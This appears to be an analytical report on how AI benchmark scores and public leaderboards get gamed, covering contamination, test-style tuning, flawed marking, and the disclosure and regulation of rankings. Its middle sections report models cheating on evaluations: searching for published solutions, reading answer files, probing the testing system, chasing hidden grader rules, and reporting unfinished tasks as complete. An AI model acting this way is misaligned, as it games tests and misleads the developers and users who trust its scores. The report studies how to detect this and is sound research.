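Goodhart's law helps explain why such scores are common. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down once governments relied on them to control it. A leaderboard score is good evidence of ability as long as the easiest way to raise it is to build a better model. When a high score brings customers and investors, developers look for easier ways to raise it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers who keep whatever scores best will tend to keep methods that suit the test.

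A model can get a high score without the ability being tested if it saw the answers in training, if its developer trained it for that style of test, or if it looks up the answers or exploits flaws in the marking during the test.

### Models that have seen the answers

Contamination can easily happen by accident. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source projects. For each task, a model gets the description of a real bug and the code from before the repair, and has to write a repair that passes tests it can't see. The original repairs are public, and developers train their models on public code.

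OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one of the reasons. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task to draw out details they hadn't been given. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or parts of the description word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

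The other reason was faulty marking. Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 82. In 49, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as the name of a function. In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

Contamination raises scores more when the marking is faulty. If the tests require a detail that the task description omits, a model can pass only by guessing that detail or remembering it from training. In one case the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on a 500-task test. The record had risen by about as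 much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A model that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would have scored 83.6%, so honest progress could have raised the record only slightly.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring the test, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores. But OpenAI's own model was also contaminated, and OpenAI published examples of what all three models had memorized.

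*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found even clearer contamination in base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next questions from the same test, in order, with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, along with their official solutions, and even copied a misspelling of "example". It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this copying, though a high score alone can have one.

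A developer can climb a leaderboard by training on only some of its tests. If a ranking averages 20 tests, raising one score from 60% to 100% adds two points to the average. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each test as a voter and calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first.

### Training for the style of a test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on questions similar to the ones in the test, which researchers call training on the test task, or "benchmaxxing". A student who works through past exam papers likewise learns some of the subject, but also what examiners like. Leaderboards rarely forbid this kind of training, and it is hard to detect. The Llama 4 version that did so well on Arena was a similar case, since Meta had tuned it to voters' preferences.

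One way to look for this kind of training is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updated the marking to match. *Benchleaking* tested two models on both versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are hard to interpret because the altered tasks may be harder. If that were the main reason, we would expect both models to lose similar amounts, as they did.

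Kimi's behaviour on another test is more suspicious. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in four parts, it included a range of notes for each voice. The instructions gave no ranges, but the hidden tests checked for the ones it listed. Choirs have fairly standard ranges, so these could have been a good guess. But the model produced apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Earlier researchers had also found that when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. It may have seen the tests themselves, not just similar ones.

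Kimi K3 had shown a related habit. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data, read transcripts (full records of what a model did) from 2,544 of its attempts. According to its *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the model spent much of its time trying to work out what a "grader" wanted, even when there was no grader. It also did worse on the biology tests than its coding scores suggested. That gap alone proves little, since a model can be better at programming than at biology.

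There is also evidence against widespread tuning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on tests for which leading developers had published scores with their results on tests for which they hadn't. If developers were tuning their models to the tests they publicised, the models should have looked more capable on those, but there was no statistically significant difference. The comparison averaged many models, however, so it could have missed a few that developers had tuned heavily. It also predates the models of 2026.

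### Models that look up the answers

Many tests now give a model a web browser and a computer to work on. This makes the tasks more realistic, but the model can also use them to find a published solution or search the testing system for the answer.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles from the Cybench benchmark under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 transcripts. They excluded 23 transcripts because one model had stopped without really attempting the tasks.

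| Instructions | Passes | Passes involving cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Told not to cheat | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Told that cheating means failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

With no instruction about cheating, 21 of the 22 models tried it at least once. Looking only at passes hid large differences between them:

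| Model | All passes, no instruction | Clean passes, no instruction | Clean passes, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |

Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, and the researchers estimate that a model's result can vary by about four tasks by chance. Most of the differences in the last two columns could therefore be luck, but the rise from 8 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.8 is too large to be luck. The model could solve most of these puzzles but had often looked for a shortcut. Cheating can therefore hide real ability as well as imitate it, and a count of clean passes may underrate a model that was not told to work honestly.

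"Cheating" is also a harsh word for what the models did in the first round, when nobody had forbidden them to search the web. At work, a programmer who finds an existing solution has usually done well. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the model had looked for the answer at any point, even if it might have solved the puzzle on its own. The 37.1% is therefore the share of passes that are weak evidence of ability, and some of them may have been deserved.

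Earlier audits had found much less cheating on the same test. The US government's AI testing centre reported it in about 0.3% of logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues counted more kinds of behaviour as cheating, and suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have discouraged it.

Telling models not to cheat takes almost no effort, so operators have little reason to skip it. Even under the strictest instructions, though, eight models still passed some tests by cheating. Web searches for answers became much rarer, but attempts to find answers in the testing system did not, so operators also have to block access to the answers.

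Cutting off the internet may not be enough. The files supplied with the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, included the official solutions. Datacurve, a company launching a competing test, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the answers in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions.

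### Reading transcripts

For an operator, reading transcripts is the nearest equivalent to a platform's search for suspicious behaviour, and it works even when there is only one entrant. Kouremetis and colleagues used four steps:

1. A language model read each transcript and listed any actions that looked like cheating.
2. A simple program searched for telltale patterns, such as a web search containing the name of the competition that a puzzle came from.
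3. Where the two disagreed, the language model looked at the action again in context.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked the less certain verdicts.

The researchers added the later steps because the language model overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111 messages. The pattern search, by contrast, flagged a lot of legitimate work, because solving a cybersecurity puzzle honestly can involve the same commands as stealing the answer.

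They didn't separately measure the language model's accuracy before using it. It was an Anthropic model, as were six of the 22 models examined. The pattern search and human review reduce the risk of favouritism, but an operator could reduce it further by using judges from several companies.

Transcript audits are much less useful against contamination. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need to search for it, so its transcript may look like the work of an excellent programmer. GPT-5.2 revealed its contamination by writing down what it remembered, but an operator can't rely on models doing that. Many developers also keep their models' full reasoning private.

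### A second score

An operator that finds suspect answers can publish a second score that excludes them. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside the usual pass rate, a "solve rate", the share of tasks that a model passed without any sign of cheating. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to give a second score for any part of its test that is cleaner than the rest. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged memorisation in footnotes to their coding scores and still advertised the scores.

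The *Benchleaking* researchers calculated a second score for the four base models by marking every leaked question wrong. The results are averages over 20 tests:

| Base model | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Tencent's Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's drop from first place to last doesn't show that it was the least capable, because its new score mainly measures how many leaks the researchers found. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The researchers had found leaks in 80.1% of the questions, so it could score at most 19.9%. It therefore solved about 86% of the questions with no detected leak.

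Leaving out the leaked questions would give ERNIE that 86%, which might be too generous. A question counted as leaked only when the model reproduced both it and its answer exactly, so the model may have partly memorized some of the others. Removing leaked questions can also leave too few to judge by. On HumanEval, only six problems had no detected leak, and ERNIE solved all of them.

A second score is more informative when most of the test is clean. Hy3-preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost less than 1.5 points each, so the leaks the researchers found can't explain much of their performance. Even then, the operator should check every model equally thoroughly for leaks, because a model whose memorization is harder to detect will lose fewer points.

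### New questions

Writing new questions avoids having to decide which old ones to trust, but the new ones can be flawed too. When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks as well, using AI agents and five engineers for each suspect task. The agents' review, which a researcher supervised, identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew the recommendation after five months.

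If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some were too easy because incomplete repairs could pass their tests. Others required details that a model could only guess or remember. The benchmark's replacement, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), appeared in October.

Both tests took their tasks from real software projects, where people write descriptions for colleagues who can ask questions. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately for testing, but admits that this takes a lot of resources. Keeping the questions hidden also delays leaks, but it makes faulty marking harder for outsiders to discover, and faulty marking was a large part of the problem with SWE-bench Verified.

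Altering old tasks, as MaxxBench does, should take less work than writing new ones. But the operator still has to recheck the marking, and the altered tasks can leak like any others.

New questions do little about training for a test's style, because a model keeps most of that advantage if the format stays the same.

### Giving every model the same practice

An operator could give every model the same practice for a test instead of trying to stop developers from practising. In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose training all models on the same relevant examples before testing them. A model that has already had this kind of training should gain little from more, while the others catch up.

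In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) studied how this would change developers' behaviour. In their mathematical model, each developer knows how capable every model is and decides how much to spend on practice for the test. The reward depends only on rank. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own spending.

They assumed that practice has diminishing returns, that more capable models score higher after equal practice, and that a weaker model finds it no easier to catch up at higher scores. They then proved that in any equilibrium nobody practises and the ranking matches the models' true ability. But such an equilibrium exists only if, for every model below first place,

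cost of overtaking the next model ≥ extra reward for the higher place

If first place is worth $1 million more than second, and the second-placed developer can take the lead with $50,000 of extra training, it will. The former leader will then respond, and the competition won't settle. The condition is most likely to fail when scores are close, as they are at the top of many leaderboards.

If every model gets the same practice before being ranked, a model needs more extra training to overtake another. Chen and colleagues trained different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. With no shared practice, 18 steps of extra training, or 144 examples, were enough to change the ranking. After every model had practised for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take 384,668 extra steps, or about three million examples.

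The second figure is an estimate from curves fitted to the training results, so the exact number means little. The models also came from one family and differed in size, so their abilities clearly differed. Competing models from different companies may be much closer in ability, in which case less training would change their order.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that, on reasoning tasks, the same model can also perform very differently depending on which examples it trains on. In fields such as medicine, experts would have to write these examples, which would be expensive. The paper proposes a method that needs no prepared training set.

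Giving every model equal practice also changes what the leaderboard measures. Zhang and colleagues say their method shows what models can achieve after adaptation, and that ordinary tests remain useful for judging models as released. Ordinary tests therefore suit someone choosing a chatbot, who will use it as released. Equal practice can make up for unequal familiarity with a type of question, but it doesn't give the other models answers that one of them has memorised.

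An operator can train an open-weight model on its own, but it needs the developer's cooperation to train a closed one. Several of today's best models are closed, so equal practice is easier to introduce on a leaderboard for open-weight models.

### Who ran the test?

Many leaderboard operators don't run the models themselves. Hugging Face's official leaderboards collect scores that developers or other users upload. A score can count as "verified" only if the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, which issues a cryptographic proof. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company VIDRAFT checked 1,108 results on 44 of these leaderboards and found that none was verified.

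Nobody had supplied the proof, though the scores may still have been accurate. The proof would rule out an invented score, but it wouldn't show that a model had the ability, since a contaminated model can reproduce memorised answers on any computer.

VIDRAFT competes on these leaderboards and held first place on 11 of them. This conflict of interest matters little for the count, which anyone can repeat from the public data, but more for VIDRAFT's comparison of how well developers explained their results. All 11 of VIDRAFT's first places came with notes on the method, compared with 17 of the 33 held by others.

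VIDRAFT also acknowledged that some of its leads were small. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it led by 0.12 points, well within the standard error of about 0.42. On AIME 2026, a maths test, it scored 100 by giving the most common answer from 16 attempts at each question. The average attempt scored 98.75, and the best rival had 97.7. If the rival's score was an ordinary average, more than half of VIDRAFT's 2.3-point lead came from using the most common answer.

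An operator that runs every model itself can use one method for all of them. Epoch AI does this with 484 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". The operator's own set-up can also introduce errors. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, found and fixed several faults in its testing software while running SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how it checked the set-up by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Dreadnode also ran every model itself, with the same tools and time limits, but more than a third of the passes in its first round involved cheating.

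## How much should operators disclose, and who checks them?

Operators usually keep their defences secret because attackers who know the rules can plan around them. Under the example settings for CopyCatch, a spammer with 1,000 accounts could add 5,824 likes without being caught, but only if they knew exactly how many accounts count as a suspicious group. A spammer who didn't know that number would lose accounts trying to find it.

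Secrecy didn't stop attackers in Turkey from discovering that deleted tweets still counted. They could see on the trending list within minutes whether an attack had worked, so they didn't need to see Twitter's code. A rule stays secret longer if the operator also hides its effects, as Google does when it leaves identified manipulation in its Trends data. The operator of a public ranking can't hide much, since the ranking's purpose is to show people the result.

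The best argument for openness is that outsiders found many of the problems described so far. Researchers uncovered the Turkish attacks in a public sample of tweets and the fake stars in GitHub's public records. Arena's private testing became widely known because researchers at Cohere asked why their model appeared so rarely. In a passage Willison quotes, they say they believe their questions partly prompted Arena's December 2024 post, which promised to show models at a consistent rate. LMArena replies that its testing policy had been public since March. Both may be right, because a published policy can omit what a competitor most needs to know.

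Outsiders can find a problem but can't make the operator fix it. The deletion flaw was still there more than three years after researchers reported it to Twitter.

Outside investigators often have interests of their own. Cohere competes on Arena, VIDRAFT competes on Hugging Face's leaderboards, and Datacurve found answers leaking from a test while it was launching a rival one. Competitors have the strongest motive to look for faults, and sometimes to exaggerate them. If the data is public, readers don't have to trust either side. Because the researchers had explained how they estimated a 100-point gain from private testing, LMArena could show that the estimate was too high.

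### What is safe to publish

An operator can disclose its scoring rule, its raw data, its detection rules and the penalties it has imposed. These carry different risks.

The scoring rule is the safest detail to publish. A spammer can learn from Instagram's formula to use a new hashtag, but anyone who watched the list for a week could work that out. Arena publishes its ranking code, which makes it easier to plan attacks that use votes on other models, but the Bradley–Terry method is so common that attackers would probably have guessed it. If the rule is secret, people can't tell an odd result from a dishonest one, as happened in 2010 when users thought Twitter was censoring WikiLeaks.

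X publishes much less than Instagram did. It lists the steps in its calculation and gives one relative weight, but it doesn't give the formula for a trend score or say how old an account must be and how many followers it needs before its posts count. Someone whose topic fails to trend can't use this description to find out why.

Raw data is the most useful to outsiders and the hardest to release. In its April 2026 policy, Arena says "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data", but it releases only a fraction of its data. In January 2026, LMArena reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published comparisons, equal to about 0.3% of the vote count.

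The 145,000 published comparisons are enough to test the ranking code but not to check which model is first. If they were spread evenly over 400 models, each model would have about 725 votes, and the standard error of its score would be about 13 points. That is nearly twice the gap between first and second place in November 2026. The real uncertainty would be larger because the comparisons cover several separate rankings.

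In its FAQ, Arena says the data includes prompts, results and the pairs of models, but not full conversations, which it withholds "for privacy and methodological reasons". The privacy concern is reasonable, since people tell chatbots about their health and jobs. But searching for a coordinated campaign requires data on which votes came from the same account and when. Arena could release this without any conversations by replacing account names with random codes. It could also delay the release by a few months so that attackers couldn't use the data to check on a campaign while it was running.

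Detection rules need the most protection, particularly the exact thresholds. Facebook's researchers handled this well by publishing how CopyCatch works while keeping its real settings secret. An operator can also publish how much each filter removes and its error rate. Arena publishes the amount removed for some filters, but not for the one for unusual voters. An independent auditor could inspect that filter confidentially.

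Whether operators should publish a penalty depends on who received it. Naming a company that broke the rules helps readers and may deter others, but it would be unfair to name every suspended account when many belong to people whose passwords were stolen. A full list could also show attackers which of their accounts had survived. Starting in 2018, Twitter compromised on state-backed campaigns by releasing the posts of accounts it had removed and disguising the names of smaller accounts. The June 2020 release included data on 7,340 accounts from Turkey.

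### Promoted trends

Twitter started selling places on its trending list in 2010. Twitter's *What are Promoted Trends?*, as it stood in 2014, explains that a paid topic appeared at the top of the list, marked "Promoted". Clicking it opened ordinary search results with one of the advertiser's tweets above them. Anyone could post about the topic, and Twitter removed only posts that broke its rules on spam and abuse.

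Selling places on the trending list gave Twitter a good reason to fight fake trends, because advertisers are less likely to pay for a place that a few hundred stolen accounts can take for free. But it also gave Twitter a reason to keep showing the list in Turkey when nearly half of the daily top five was fake, since it couldn't sell places on a hidden list. Twitter at least labelled the paid topics, so readers could recognise them and researchers could use them as examples of known campaigns to train a detector.

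### Arena's customers

In September 2025, Arena began selling evaluations to the developers it ranks, though it doesn't sell places on its leaderboard. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers get detailed analysis based on users' feedback, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times.

Arena's sales were running at $30 million a year by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, though Constantin notes that customers pay for what they use, so this income isn't guaranteed to recur. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). That brought its total funding to about $450 million.

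Arena has repeatedly promised that money won't affect the rankings. When it became a company in 2025, LMArena wrote that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust or great science". When it launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has described the public leaderboard as a charity. No one can pay to add a model to it or remove one, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to an interview with him. In *$100M in eight months*, he calls Arena "a free and independent platform".

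In its October funding announcement, Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. At the same time, Arena released a new ranking that measures problems such as models reporting unfinished tasks as complete. Developers may care even more about this ranking, because a low place suggests their models are dishonest.

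None of the evidence here shows that Arena has favoured a customer, and its public ranking code would make it hard to simply add points to a score. Favouritism would be easier to hide in the decisions Arena makes before the code runs: which votes to filter out, how often each model appears, when a new model has enough votes to be listed and when its score stops being preliminary. An auditor with only the published data couldn't check most of these decisions.

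The interests of Arena's customers sometimes conflict with those of its readers. If a developer pays for each version it tests, Arena earns more from 27 versions than from three, so it has a financial reason to reject the limit that Singh and colleagues recommended. Guaranteed delivery times may also require Arena to show a customer's model more often, so that it collects votes in time. The April policy allows this. It reserves at least 20% of comparisons for pairs of public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Arena says it reweights the votes so that showing a model more often doesn't bias its score, but the developer still gets more data.

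Some of Arena's investors also own stakes in the companies it ranks. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures co-led the October round. Lightspeed had led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Large technology investors often back many AI companies, so Arena might have had trouble finding investors without such stakes. Arena should still disclose these interests on the leaderboard itself.

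Competition would make favouritism riskier because readers could compare two vote-based rankings and ask why they differed. But Yupp, which Constantin describes as the only other startup of this kind, closed in March 2026.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings of those bonds. After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators barred the employees who decide ratings from taking part in sales. Arena could adopt the same rule and label its customers on the leaderboard, as Twitter labelled promoted trends. It could also let an outside auditor check whether its filters treat customers differently from everyone else.

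### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state in their terms the main factors they use to rank what users see, and why some matter more than others. They don't have to publish a formula or any thresholds. The rule applies to any recommender system, which the Act defines broadly enough to include a trending list.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on a profile of the user. This may be why X doesn't tailor the trends beside a user's main feed in the EU, though it does elsewhere. These platforms must also assess the risk that people will manipulate their services with fake accounts, and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

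The Act also gives researchers a legal route to data, which has mattered more since Twitter ended free access to most of its data in 2023. Very large platforms must let qualifying researchers study public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request non-public data, such as which accounts a platform excluded from a count.

Enforcement has concentrated on access to data rather than trending lists:

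| Date | Action by the European Commission |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to get |
| December 2025 | Fined X €120 million for restricting researchers' access, misleading users with its blue checkmarks and keeping an inadequate advertising archive |
| January 2026 | Extended an investigation of X to cover the risks from its recommender systems |

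These rules might not have helped the researchers who made the main discoveries described earlier. Research under the Act must concern risks within the EU, so a study of Turkey's trending list might not qualify. Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests, which would probably rule out a Cohere team investigating a rival. This requirement helps keep competitors from getting platforms' data, but it also excludes some of the people most likely to notice unfair treatment.

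### What Chinese law requires

China regulates trending lists much more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid platforms from using algorithms to create fake accounts or likes, manipulate rankings or control lists of popular searches. In a campaign that began in November 2024, regulators also went further than the EU by telling platforms to publish how these lists work and keep records that would let someone verify them.

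The same rules require platforms to prominently display material that reflects "mainstream values", including in trending lists. So Chinese law forbids companies from manipulating the lists for their own purposes but requires them to favour content the government approves of.

Regulators have used their powers in both ways. In June 2020, before the current rules, they made the social platform Weibo suspend its trending list for a week. They accused it of interfering with the spread of news about an executive at Alibaba, and Weibo had a real conflict of interest because Alibaba owned a large stake in it. In September 2025 they punished Weibo and two other platforms, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu, for giving too many prominent places to celebrity gossip, which may be trivial but is often what people are really talking about.

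Under the 2022 rules, a platform that manipulates a list can be fined only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). Suspending the list for a week probably costs the platform far more.

### Do leaderboards have similar duties?

AI leaderboards have few comparable duties. The Digital Services Act applies mainly to services that publish material from their users. It probably covers Hugging Face's trending list, because users upload the projects on it. Arena's ranking is harder to classify, since Arena calculates and publishes the ranking itself. Even if the Act applied, Arena would probably be too small to fall under its requirements for audits and access to private data. IT之家 reports that Arena attracts tens of millions of visitors a month, but that figure covers the whole world, not just the EU.

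The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested them, but it doesn't regulate independent organisations that rank the results.

Ordinary consumer law does forbid operators from deceiving people about what a ranking means. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against LendEDU, a website that ranked student loans and other financial products. LendEDU had told readers that payments didn't affect its rankings while selling higher positions, and it agreed to pay $350,000. An AI leaderboard that sold places while promising neutrality could face a similar case. Regulators could therefore hold Arena to its promises, but somebody would first have to find evidence that it had broken them.

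### Punishing accounts and companies

A social platform loses almost nothing by suspending a suspicious account, because it has millions of others and few people will notice. The main danger is punishing the wrong person, especially when an attacker has taken over a real user's account. The Digital Services Act therefore requires platforms to give reasons for a suspension and to let the user appeal free of charge for at least six months afterwards. The user can also take the dispute to an outside body.

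A leaderboard has far fewer entrants, and readers want to see most of them. If Arena banned Google, it would remove the two leading text models of November 2026 and make the table less useful. It might also lose a large customer. ImageNet, an academic project, could ask Baidu not to enter for a year without worrying about sales. ARC Prize, a non-profit, can threaten permanent bans more credibly than a company that depends on developers for its income.

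Arena's April 2026 policy mostly penalises individual models rather than their developers. Arena removes a model if the released version differs from the tested one, if its developer misses a promised release date or if access to it ends within 30 days. In each case, the model can return after a new test. The policy doesn't state any penalty for false votes or describe an appeals process, though it gives an email address for feedback.

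Arena may be right not to automatically penalize models that benefit from false votes. If it did, a rival could get a model removed by voting for it from obviously fake accounts, and so could a gambler who had bet on the second-place model. Arena should always remove the false votes, but punish a developer only with evidence that the developer was responsible.

When Arena has that evidence, suspending the developer's private tests might work better than a ban. Readers would still see the developer's public models, but the developer would lose its early scores and some of its data. A permanent note beside the affected model would also stop the developer from quietly repairing its reputation a month later. Arena would lose revenue from the suspended tests, so people outside sales should make the decision, using penalties set in advance.

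### Closing the list

Sometimes operators decide a list is no longer worth defending. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018, four years after launching it. It said that people found the section less and less useful, and that it was available in only five countries and accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers on average.

Facebook didn't give manipulation as a reason, but Trending had already caused it trouble. In May 2016 the news site Gizmodo reported claims by former staff that Facebook's editors had kept conservative news off the list. Facebook denied any systematic bias, but that August it dismissed the editors and relied more on its algorithm. Within days, the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. People had distrusted the editors because they couldn't see how topics were chosen, and the algorithm was no easier to check.

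YouTube removed its Trending page in July 2025. It said that visits had fallen sharply over five years and that one list no longer suited an audience divided into many communities with their own trends. It directed viewers to separate charts for music, podcasts and film trailers. Smaller charts can reflect what people in each community watch, but they may be easier to manipulate because an entry needs fewer views to rank.

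Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models in about two years. Its team said the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and the ranking could encourage developers to pursue improvements that no longer mattered. Of the three operators, only Hugging Face cited the list's effect on the people it ranked as a reason for closing it. The closure removed a target for gaming, but it also ended a service that ran the same tests on thousands of open models, using the operator's own computers.
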